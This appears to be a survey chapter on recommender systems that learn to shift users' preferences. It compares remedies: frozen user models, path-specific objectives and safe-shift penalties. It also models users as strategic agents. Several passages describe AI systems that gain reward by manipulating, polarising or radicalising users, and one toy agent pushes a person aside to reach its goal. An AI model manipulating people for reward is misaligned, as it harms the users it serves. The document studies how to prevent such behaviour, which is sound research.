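Myopic training gives up all planning, including useful planning, and selection or retraining can reintroduce a longer horizon. A designer could instead let the system plan ahead but change the reward it gets for influencing users' preferences. Farquhar and colleagues score each recommendation as if it had no effect on the user's preferences, so the system gets no reward for changing them. Carroll and colleagues predict how a policy would shift preferences and penalise departures from shifts they consider safe. Both methods compare each user with the same person under a hypothetical different recommender, and most of their difficulties come from that comparison.

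### Freezing a model of the user

Everitt and colleagues proposed the simplest design, which rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a frozen model that the company no longer updates. Changing users' opinions then earns the recommender no reward, but the posts it shows still affect the predicted clicks, so it still has an incentive to show people what they like.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, examines this design, and a reply to the post gives an example of it working. A system suggests up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first suggestion they do not click. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so keen on pandas that they click on every later one. Five cat suggestions bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063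 + 0.031 = 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda suggestions bring 5 × 0.4 = 2, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. A frozen model predicts a probability of 0.4 for every panda post, which comes to 0.66 clicks, so a system rewarded for predicted clicks shows cats.

The frozen model has to predict what the original user would click on. Everitt and colleagues warn that it must not include the effect of posts the user has already read, and they suggest training it on posts offered individually. The reply to Armstrong and Gorman points out that using one post per user would leave far less training data and probably make recommendations much worse. If the platform instead pools clicks from many users, separating original opinions from influenced ones becomes very hard. The recommender can then regain its influence through the training data, as Kenton and colleagues found when they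 examined this design.

### Robust and delicate parts of the state

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the frozen model. They split the state into a robust part, S, which the agent may use as a means to reward, and a *delicate* part, Z, which it should not. A part of the state is delicate if it has two properties:

- **Subtle:** designers find it hard to specify a reward for it.
- **Manipulable:** an agent that deliberately tries to influence it can easily do harm.

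A state can be delicate for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to specify one. The agent may be able to disable the part of the system that would penalise it. The law may forbid deliberate influence on the state, as it often does with asset prices. Or an institution may want to keep roles separate, as when a judge has to apply the law without weighing the political consequences. In a feed, users' preferences are delicate, but the bandwidth videos use is not, because the company knows what it costs.

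The *path-specific objective* counts only the reward that reaches the agent without passing through the delicate state. Up to a constant, the score of an action *a* is

score(a) = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

Here U is the total reward if the agent takes action *a* now and then follows the policy it expects to follow, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the values the delicate state would have had after that default. The robust state responds to *a* as usual. Because the agent's choice cannot alter Z_ā, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state by the path test.

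In the earlier bicycle example, an ordinary feed could earn 4.5 clicks over ten steps by shifting the user's taste, or 3.0 by showing comedy. If that taste would not have changed under the default, the path-specific objective counts every bicycle video at its initial 0.1 clicks, or 1.0 over ten steps, so the feed shows comedy.

An agent with a path-specific objective can still plan ahead in other ways, such as giving up clicks today to win a user's loyalty, provided the designer has classed loyalty as robust. *MONA*, by contrast, removes the control incentive on every later state. Unlike many remedies for reward tampering, path-specific objectives also allow the delicate state to affect the rest of the world.

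### Three ways to estimate the baseline

To calculate the score, a designer has to estimate how preferences would have developed after the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

| Method | Preferences used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those the user would develop under a trusted reference policy | A good simulation of the user and the system |
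| State baseline | Those that follow from a rule about how preferences usually change | Knowledge of how they change |
| Fixed state | Those on record at a chosen moment | A record, and little change since |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. The frozen preference model is a fixed state. In all three, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the control incentive returns.

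The effect of a fixed state depends on when the designer fixes it. If the designer freezes preferences on the user's first day, the feed will go out of date, as Kasirzadeh and Evans feared. Recording preferences again before every decision picks up new interests, but it also makes any change the feed caused part of the new starting point.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short path. The person's position is the delicate state.

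An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and takes the short path, for a return of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it calculates a return of 0 for barging and then taking the short path. It therefore takes the long path, for a return of 1. The lower return is intended, because the reward leaves out the harm to the person. With a penalty of 11 for that harm, the ordinary agent's behaviour would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would score 1. Designers could easily specify the penalty in this example, but the method is meant for cases in which they cannot.

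The path-specific agent also adapts to changes it was not trying to cause. In another version, the agent takes a random action with probability 0.1 at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path. Its average return rises to 1.43, or 0.9 once the penalty for barging is included. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers often want this flexibility. It is less desirable in a feed, because a system that had accidentally made someone more partisan would then recommend content to suit their new preferences and gain the extra clicks.

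### A test on simulated readers

For a test closer to recommendation, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which has ten types of user, ten types of article, and an outer loop that copies the most accurate networks. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, since they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

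They changed only the score that the outer loop used to choose which networks to copy. The new score used baseline interests in place of the current interests of a network's users. The policy baseline used the interests users would have developed under uniformly random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each type's interest in its favourite subject grows slightly at every step. The fixed state used the interests from the start of the run.

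Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and loyalty drifted as much as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Context swapping, the rotation of learners between copies of the environment, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

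In this simulation, selection had created the incentive, and the researchers knew exactly how interests change. The results show that researchers can use the objective to weaken such an incentive with little effort when the baseline is easy to calculate, but interests still drifted under all three versions.

### Why removing the incentive does not ensure safety

Interests drifted even when the simulated recommender chose articles at random. A random policy has no objective, but every article it shows makes readers more interested in that subject. An accurate recommender causes faster drift because it gives readers what they already like, and so shows each reader the same subjects more often. It would do so even without any incentive to change people.

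Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. A single counterexample can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

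Theoretical work suggests that removing the incentive to influence preferences may not prevent the influence. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a contextual bandit that treats preferences as fixed, although users drift towards whatever it shows them. The bandit does not plan ahead or model changes in users, so it has no incentive to change their preferences. In the paper's model, it can still polarise users when it explores less and relies more on what it has already learned. A path-specific objective would not help, because there is no incentive to remove.

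Content that the objective rewards can also influence the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose present views make radicalising content the most interesting to them. A frozen model predicts many clicks for this content, so the system shows it and the user becomes more radical. Armstrong and Gorman argue that when influence and reward are statistically linked in this way, an agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the user on purpose. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the resulting influence is a side effect.

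In 2024, Carroll and colleagues introduced a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, which also covers influence that is a side effect. In one of their examples, a system earns reward only for making its actions as unpredictable as possible, so its best policy is to act at random. If random actions change people, the system has an incentive to influence them under this definition.

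### What experiments cannot identify

The path-specific score also depends on a quantity that experiments alone cannot measure once effects extend beyond one time step. Suppose a recommendation changes how often a user visits next month. The score should count the direct effect of those visits on clicks, but not their effect through gradual changes in the user's tastes. It therefore combines the visits the user would make after the recommendation with the tastes the same user would have after the default. A randomised experiment can measure visits in one group and tastes in another, but it cannot measure both for the same user because each user is in only one group.

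Averages from the two groups are not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the recommendation half of users visit ten times and half visit twice. After the default, half have tastes that lead to 0.6 clicks a visit and half have tastes that lead to 0.2. If the frequent visitors are the people with the stronger tastes, the average is

½ × 10 × 0.6 + ½ × 2 × 0.2 = 3.2 clicks

If the frequent visitors are the people with the weaker tastes, it is

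½ × 10 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.6 = 1.6 clicks

The experiment would produce the same data in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues rely here on a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, which states when experiments can identify an effect along chosen paths.

In a simulator, a designer can run the same user twice with the same random events and observe both outcomes, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. Further assumptions about how the two outcomes are related would also allow an estimate. Farquhar and colleagues list other practical obstacles: someone has to draw the causal diagram, at least partly observe psychological states such as beliefs, and decide, on ethical grounds, which parts of the state are delicate.

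### Predicting shifts before deployment

In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues start with the simulator. Most earlier simulations of recommenders' effects used hand-written rules for how people change. Carroll and colleagues instead learn how preferences change from logs of what a platform showed and what users chose:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices, and outputs a probability for each preference the user might have next.
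2. A choice model, which the researchers specify in advance, converts those preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices in the logs.
3. To try out a new policy, the researchers let it pick a slate, simulate the user's choice, add both to the user's history, and repeat.
4. Averaging many simulated futures gives an estimate of the preferences the policy would produce.

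A company could then see, before launch, whether a new policy is likely to push users somewhere different from the current one.

The logs contain choices but not preferences, so the result depends on the choice model in step 2. The experiments use a standard model, in which users are more likely to pick items they value more. Carroll and colleagues consider some such assumption almost unavoidable. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, it still predicted preferences about as well as a calculation that used the true rules of change, although larger errors made its predictions worse. This is reassuring only if real people choose roughly as the model assumes. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that inferring what people prefer requires introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices.

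Earlier recommenders may already have pushed the users in the logs to extremes, and a forecast that starts from their current preferences would miss this. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's original preferences from their later behaviour, so that they can simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different policy from the start.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

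It would be very hard to list every undesirable change of preference. Carroll and colleagues instead name a few kinds of change that they trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They use two:

- **Initial preferences:** the user does not change at all. They describe this option as very crude.
- **Natural shifts:** the user changes as they would if they could take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. No such user exists, so the researchers substitute the changes that random slates would produce.

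They then measure how far a policy departs from a safe shift. For each item the user chooses, they subtract its value according to the safe preferences from its value according to the user's current ones, and add up the differences:

D = Σ E[ value(xₜ, uₜ) − value(xₜ, uₜ^safe) ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step *t*, uₜ is the user's preference at that step, and uₜ^safe is the preference the user would have had under the safe shift.

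In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose a user starts at 130° and the feed moves them to 270°, then shows them items at 270°. The current user values each item at 1, but the original user would have valued it at cos 140° = −0.77, so every step adds 1.77 to the distance D. D can also miss a change. If the user moves from 130° to 150° and the feed shows items at 140°, both versions of the user value the items equally and D is zero. D therefore measures how differently the two versions of the user value the items shown, not how far the user has moved.

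The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Collecting the terms turns it into a weighted sum, and Carroll and colleagues give the three parts equal weight:

value(xₜ, uₜ) + value(xₜ, u₀) + value(xₜ, uₜ^natural)

The objective thus scores each item by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences (u₀), and the preferences they would have had under random slates. The last two terms resemble path-specific scores with a fixed state and a policy baseline, but they differ because the user still chooses the item with their current preferences, so a path through those preferences remains. The penalty weakens the incentive to change users but does not remove it, because a policy can still gain if the change raises the first score by more than it lowers the other two combined.

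### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues trained their network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The simulated users' preferences started near 130°, and users tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users became more predictable near 80° and much more predictable near 270°, so a system rewarded for engagement could get more reward by moving them towards 270°. Under random slates, users drifted towards 80°. Reinforcement learning (RL) drove them strongly towards 270°, and a myopic system did so less strongly.

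To separate the merits of the penalty from errors in the learned model, the researchers first trained and scored the systems using the true rules of change:

| Items scored by | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
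| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the unpenalised RL system scored 35 per cent worse than the unpenalised myopic one, which scored 40 per cent worse than the penalised RL system. The 35 per cent gap is informative because neither system was trained on the sum. The 40 per cent gap is much less informative, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise exactly this sum and their high scores mainly confirm that the training worked. Better evidence is that preferences stayed closer to both safe shifts under penalised RL.

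Penalised RL produced 30 per cent less engagement than ordinary RL and 8 per cent less than the myopic system, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Engineers at YouTube and Kuaishou reported improvements of less than 1 per cent in viewing time or time in the app as successes, so a company would find a loss of either size very hard to accept. A real platform might lose much less, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. The penalised myopic system did better than the ordinary myopic one on every measure, including engagement, but that may be an accident of this environment, since the researchers call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary".

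The penalised RL system's recommendations also scored higher when judged by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). A penalty meant to prevent manipulation can therefore make a feed slow to adapt when users' preferences change, which is also what critics object to in a frozen model.

A real company would not know the true rules of preference change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained both RL systems entirely on the learned model. Under the true rules, the penalised system then scored 15.52 with 14 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised one, which scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, so a company relying on it would have chosen the better system. But its score for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than double the true score, and it valued that system's items at 1.48 by users' natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.83.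 A company that tested only the unpenalised system would therefore have wrongly concluded that the items suited its users' natural preferences.

Conditions for learning were also favourable. Half of the training histories came from a policy that showed the same slate as the random recommender 80 per cent of the time, so the network had plenty of data on a policy close to the baseline. Most commercial logs contain far less of this data. The simulated users also had to choose something from every slate and could not leave.

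### What each remedy forbids and has to know

| | Path-specific objective | Shift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Influence as a means to reward | Earns nothing | Costs something, but can still pay |
| Influence as a side effect | Not counted | Penalised |
| Influence the user would welcome | Earns nothing | Penalised unless it counts as safe |
| Preferences to predict | Those under the baseline | Those under the baseline and the new policy |
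| Other knowledge required | Which parts of the state are delicate, and how they affect reward | How people choose, given their preferences |

Removing the incentive to influence preferences suits cases where harm comes mainly from systems learning to change people because doing so raises reward. It deals with the cause and still lets the system adapt to users whose tastes change for other reasons. A penalty is the better protection if people are easily changed by accident, because it applies however the change came about. A designer could also combine the two, for example by penalising side effects in a system whose reward already ignores changed preferences.

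*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) criticises both remedies for ignoring whether the user wants to change. In its example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A feed that gradually gave him the taste would benefit him, but a path-specific objective would not reward this change, and the penalty would discourage it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system cannot distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones by cause and effect alone, so it has to learn which preferences people want to have.

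They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it believes they like, so that someone could reject the belief that they like 1970s musicals. They acknowledge that this leaves a loophole, since a system required to respect people's wishes about their own preferences may benefit from changing those wishes.

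### The choice of baseline

Both remedies treat some way for users' preferences to develop as acceptable and judge the system by how far preferences depart from it. Random recommendations reflect the catalogue, so they are not a neutral baseline, even though nobody has selected them for their effects. If most of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, the "natural" users will be people who have seen a lot of celebrity gossip.

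Random content can also polarise users. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result about biased assimilation, the idea behind their own model. Under biased assimilation, a population almost certainly becomes polarised in the long run, even if everyone sees the same content, chosen uniformly at random. If real users behaved this way, a penalty based on natural shifts would not apply to a feed that polarised them exactly as much as random content does.

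Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but favours the preferences the user had when the records began, including any influence from earlier recommenders. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, Dean and Morgenstern propose a scheme that minimises the effect of recommendations on a user's initial opinion. This would suit a news site that wanted to leave its readers' politics alone, but it would be a poor design for a language course, because students take the course in order to change.

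A designer who refuses to rank preferences therefore still makes a value judgement by choosing a baseline. Choosing a baseline is easier than ranking every possible preference, and a company can state its choice openly. But the choice determines which changes in preferences the system will ignore, which it will resist, and which it will treat as the user's own.

### Evidence from real data

Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated users. The later work that comes closest to a test on real users is *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024). Chee and colleagues model how recommendations affect people's tendency to consume harmful content, and look for policies that balance clicks against that harm. In a simulation of film recommendation that starts from real data, their policies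 achieve both aims together better than the alternatives do, but the changes in users' tastes are still simulated. Their method also requires someone to say which content is harmful, a judgement that the other two methods try to avoid.

*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) follows real readers in a book dataset. When a reader's mix of genres changed between periods, the model's numerical description of that reader changed by a corresponding amount. This shows a model can track shifts in real behaviour, but not that it can attribute them to a recommender. Lankireddy and colleagues note that this line of work focuses mainly on shifts with outside causes.

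*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) explains why researchers keep using simulation. Nobody can observe what a user would have experienced without the recommender, and randomly withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial objections. The paper therefore tests its rules for protecting users' welfare on simulated travellers with different personalities and levels of trust in the system.

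The obstacle is smaller for checking a model than for running a platform. Carroll and colleagues' method predicts how people's preferences would develop under random slates, and a company could test its predictions by showing random slates to a small random group of customers for a few months. Testing one customer in a thousand would cost far less than the week in which the bookshop Mitos switched off recommendations for everyone. If the model's predictions for that group were wrong, the company would know not to base a penalty on them.

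## Treating the user as a second agent

The remedies in the previous section depend on a rule for how people react to recommendations, which a company could try to estimate from its logs. But people also learn how a feed works and act on what they learn. Someone who enjoys a cat video may skip it to avoid getting many more. To represent this, we can model the user as a second agent with their own actions and goals, rather than as part of the environment.

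### Two players and one feed

The general model is a Markov game. Like an MDP, it has states and transition probabilities, but each player has their own actions and reward function. For a video feed, it might look like this:

- The **state** includes the viewing record, the time of day and the user's mood.
- The **feed's action** is to show a video, and its reward is the minutes watched.
- The **user's action** is to watch, skip, like or close the app. The user's reward is whatever they get out of the evening, including time for other things.
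- The **next state** depends on both actions.

The players also have different information. The user knows what they enjoy but can only guess how videos are selected, while the feed records what the user clicks but not whether they enjoyed it. The game is "general-sum", meaning one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Both gain when the feed finds a video the user loves, but another hour of half-watched clips may benefit only the platform.

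In a game, each player's best policy depends on the other's, so the modeler has to specify who adapts to whom. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy and the other then chooses its best response. The platform leads if it keeps its ranking rule fixed while users work out how to get what they want from it, and users lead if their habits are stable and the platform trains on those habits.

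### Clicking to steer the feed

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models the platform as the leader, which commits to a rule that turns early clicks into later recommendations. New users then see a random mix of content during a trial period, and afterwards the platform serves them only one kind. A click is worth 1 to the user if they like the item and −1 if they don't, and a skip is worth 0.

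In the paper's main example, a majority and a minority both like mainstream content, but each group also likes a kind of content that the other dislikes. Suppose minority users like 90 per cent of mainstream items and 90 per cent of items in their own niche. An initial trial offers one item on average, equally likely to be any of the three kinds, and later recommendations count twice as much as the trial. If a minority user clicks on something mainstream and nothing niche during the trial, the platform classifies them as a majority user and recommends content they dislike.

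A minority user who clicks on everything they like earns 0.6 on average during the trial. The platform then classifies them correctly with probability 0.808, so later recommendations are worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.808 = 1.45, for a total of 2.05. If they skip all mainstream content, they earn only 0.3 during the trial, but the platform always classifies them correctly, so the total is 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. The user is therefore better off skipping mainstream content even when they like it.

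Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will click on niche items they dislike. Under the rule in this example, those clicks would gain them nothing, because anyone who avoids mainstream content already gets niche recommendations. However, some people in the survey that accompanies the model report clicking this way.

The waste in this model comes from having to communicate through clicks, since the platform and its users have identical goals. Exaggeration also harms other members of the group, because the platform comes to expect exaggerated clicks from all of them. As one remedy, Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic incognito mode for mainstream content, which would let minority users watch it freely but give the platform less evidence about who they are.

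### Why clicks stop being a record of preference

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, examine how strategic clicking affects a platform's data. A *naive* user does whatever is best at the moment, so their clicks do not depend on the algorithm, whereas a *strategic* user's clicks do, because they consider how the platform will respond in the long run.

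In one example from Cen and colleagues, a platform recognises three kinds of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone enjoys 60 per cent of horror films and 10 per cent of comedies. If they click on whatever they enjoy, the platform puts them in the third group and shows them equal amounts of horror and comedy, so they enjoy 35 per cent of what they see. If they ignore every comedy, they see almost nothing but horror and enjoy nearly 60 per cent. A platform that earns money from clicks gains too. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting, the platform never does worse with strategic users than with naive ones, as long as the algorithm stays the same.

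The difficulty arises when the platform considers changing its algorithm, for example by demoting violent films. This person has never clicked on comedy in the platform's logs, so the platform will predict a large loss of clicks. But the person might respond by clicking on the comedies they had been ignoring. Cen and colleagues construct a case in which the platform predicts a loss from such a change but would actually gain. They also prove that predictions can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can represent nearly any pattern of clicking.

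The off-policy correction that YouTube applied to its logs would not solve this problem, because it assumes that someone who skipped a comedy under the old system would skip it under the new one. An estimate of induced preference shifts could fail in the same way. If clicks change after a new algorithm launches, users may have changed their tastes or only their tactics.

A platform could switch to a signal that users do not think about, such as viewing time, but users may learn about that too and adapt again. Cen and colleagues instead recommend "trustworthy" algorithms, which guarantee users a minimum benefit and give them no reason to disguise their preferences. In practice, they suggest that platforms offer users several algorithms to choose from and better ways to give feedback.

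### Evidence that people do this

An experimenter can separate users' strategic behaviour from their tastes by changing what they believe about an algorithm without changing the recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They analysed 657 people, who each listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one random group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second rated 6.4.

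The researchers also told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more ratings than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more information.

People who heard that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer ratings than people who heard nothing about the algorithm, although their instructions did not mention ratings. This suggests that they were not simply doing what the instructions hinted at. The evidence for careful planning is weaker. If people were adjusting their behavior to suit the algorithm, the promise of recommendations should have strengthened the effect of knowing what it tracked, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

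Real platforms seldom tell users what they track, so the experiment may overstate how precisely people adapt. When the researchers asked participants about the platforms they normally use, about 47 per cent described strategic behaviour. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten sessions and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. In Haupt and colleagues' survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60 per cent said they acted to influence their feeds. The most common method, which 21 per cent mentioned, was watching the kind of thing they wanted more of, which need not involve pretence. Others hide information from TikTok. One respondent is interested in hiking but follows no hikers, and says that TikTok does not know about this interest.

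*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposing view that users mostly pick what they prefer at the moment and that strategic behaviour is probably limited. Both views can be true if many people adjust their clicks occasionally but few do so all the time. Neither the experiment nor the survey measured whether these tactics improved anyone's recommendations.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

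*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who do not fully control their own behaviour. A deliberate "system 2" decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive "system 1" determines how long they stay. Here the users lead by committing to how often they will accept each kind of item, and the algorithm responds in the way that maximises engagement. After each choice, the algorithm updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

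One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run of calm music is worth 5 to this listener and lasts four songs, while a run of the singer's music is worth 4 and lasts eight. Most other listeners do want the singer, so the platform offers the singer first. Accepting brings 4 every time. Refusing brings nothing once, but it shows the platform that this listener is different, and they get calm music from then on. If the listener discounts the future by a factor γ at each choice, refusing is better when

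5γ / (1 − γ) > 4 / (1 − γ), or γ > 0.8

Shirali expresses this as a horizon. Write r_calm and r_singer for the two rewards. The listener's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), has to exceed

r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer) = 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 choices

A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, although calm music would serve them better. The horizon needed to refuse the singer grows as the two rewards get closer in value, and would be 50 choices if the singer's music were worth 4.9. The loss at each choice would be small, but it would continue for as long as the listener used the service. If enough listeners want calm music, nobody needs this foresight, because those listeners can get the platform to offer it from the start.

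Now suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs the listener 0.5 in effort. The button reveals what kind of listener they are, so they no longer have to refuse the singer completely. They still have to accept less than half the time. Otherwise the platform would get at least as much listening from the singer's eight songs as from four calm ones, even after identifying the listener correctly. The first choice is now worth about 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 0, and the required horizon falls to

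(5 − 1.5) / (5 − 4) = 3.5 choices

The button helps because it lets the user tell the platform something without giving up the music. The effort of pressing it does not help, since a button that took less effort would bring the horizon closer to 3.

Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to every group's strategy. These assumptions seem more demanding than a horizon of five choices within one session. The work is theoretical, and users' interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the algorithm can tempt a listener who wants calm music at work but cannot change that preference.

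### Users who limit their own drift

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users' opinions do change. After a click, a user's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion, the current opinions of the people around them, and the recommendation. After a skip, the average excludes the recommendation. The platform's reward is the number of clicks. The user values the content but also wants to stay close to their original opinion. A *reactive* user therefore checks how far their opinion has moved from the original, and divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number whenever that distance reaches a set tolerance.

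As an invented example, suppose a user without friends starts with an opinion of 0 and the feed always recommends content at 1. The weights are 0.5 for the original opinion, 0.3 for the current one and 0.2 for the recommendation. If the user always clicks, their opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and eventually to about 0.29. A reactive user with a tolerance of 0.1 clicks half as often after the first step, and if they skip the next recommendation, their opinion falls from 0.2 to 0.075.

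Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, the probability of clicking falls to zero. The user then stops using the recommendations, which protects them from direct influence, but friends who still click can pass the influence on. Under their rule, the probability never rises again, and the proofs assume a feed that keeps recommending the same thing, so the user cannot steer it towards something better.

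The rule also depends on users noticing that their opinion has changed and wanting the old one back, and a person whom the feed has thoroughly persuaded may do neither.

### Habit and planning in the same user

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, use a Markov game in which neither side commits first and both learn by trial and error. The user values each action by mixing two estimates:

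value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The habitual value comes from past rewards, and the planned value comes from thinking through what will follow. Suppose scrolling has a habitual value of 5 and a planned value of 1, while going for a walk has a habitual value of 2 and a planned value of 4. At β = 0.3, scrolling scores 3.8 and the walk 2.6, so the user scrolls. At β = 0.7, the scores are 2.2 and 3.4, and the user goes for the walk.

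In the simulation, a short visit to social media can turn into a long one with harmful after-effects. When the recommender was built only to maximise engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up showing what Livella and colleagues class as addicted behaviour. They then added a second module, which received a reward when users stayed away and a penalty when sessions ran long. This reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform. When each interaction updated both modules, use became more stable and balanced. Livella and colleagues describe the reduction in addiction as substantial, but all the users were synthetic.

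Shirali's button would do little to help someone with a low β, who may start a long session despite knowing it is a bad idea. In Livella and colleagues' design, the platform restrains the user.

### Assistance games

Both players in an assistance game have the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. The human's actions can teach the machine this goal, which it tries to serve while still uncertain about it. Haupt and colleagues note that their model could be framed this way, with a recommender as the machine and many humans instead of one.

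If the user's goal is fixed, an assistance game gives the recommender no incentive to change it. A causal influence diagram of the game would have no arrow from the recommendations to the goal, so the recommender could do better only by learning the goal and serving it. This is an improvement on rewarding clicks, but it requires a system that infers goals from behaviour, which is harder when users click strategically.

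The guarantee no longer holds if recommendations can change the user's goal. The designer then has to decide whether the shared reward means the user's goal at the start, at each step or at the end. Dynamic-reward MDPs make this choice explicit. In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by his preferences at that step, three steps of influence score higher than inaction even if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, influence scores 300 and inaction scores −80. An assistant that did not know his starting state would still influence him, because that scores higher in both cases.

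When a feed has to guess what a user wants, that uncertainty can add an incentive to make the user more predictable. An assistant that could ask the user would have less of this incentive, provided that asking took little effort and the answers were reliable. Scoring everything by the user's original goal would risk locking that goal in, as scoring by initial reward does.

### What these models ask of users

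| Model | Who commits first | What the system maximises | What can change in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues | Platform | The user's enjoyment | Tactics |
| Cen and colleagues, 2023 | Platform | Its own payoff, such as clicks | Tactics |
| Shirali | Users | Length of engagement | Tactics |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Neither | Clicks | Opinions and click rate |
| Livella and colleagues | Neither | Accepted recommendations, with a second module against long sessions | Habits and plans |

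Treating the user as an agent corrects an omission in models where people only react. Such models cannot represent someone who refuses a video because of what watching it would lead to, or distinguish that refusal from dislike. Designers who rely on them can also miss easy improvements such as Shirali's button, whose value comes from what it lets users communicate.

This approach requires strong assumptions about what users know. In the models with the platform as leader, users know its rule exactly. Real users rely on what researchers call folk theories, and someone who acts on a wrong one could make their own feed worse. Cen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that full knowledge is a strong assumption, but expect mistaken beliefs to make the platform's data problems worse.

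Steering the feed is also harder for some users than for others. In Haupt and colleagues' example, the majority can click on whatever they like, while the minority has to give up content it enjoys. In Shirali's model, the people who plan least far ahead get the worst feed, and they are also most in need of protection. The researchers mostly place the responsibility on platforms, since nearly all their remedies are changes that a platform would have to make. A company could still cite such models to argue that dissatisfied users should have trained their feeds better.

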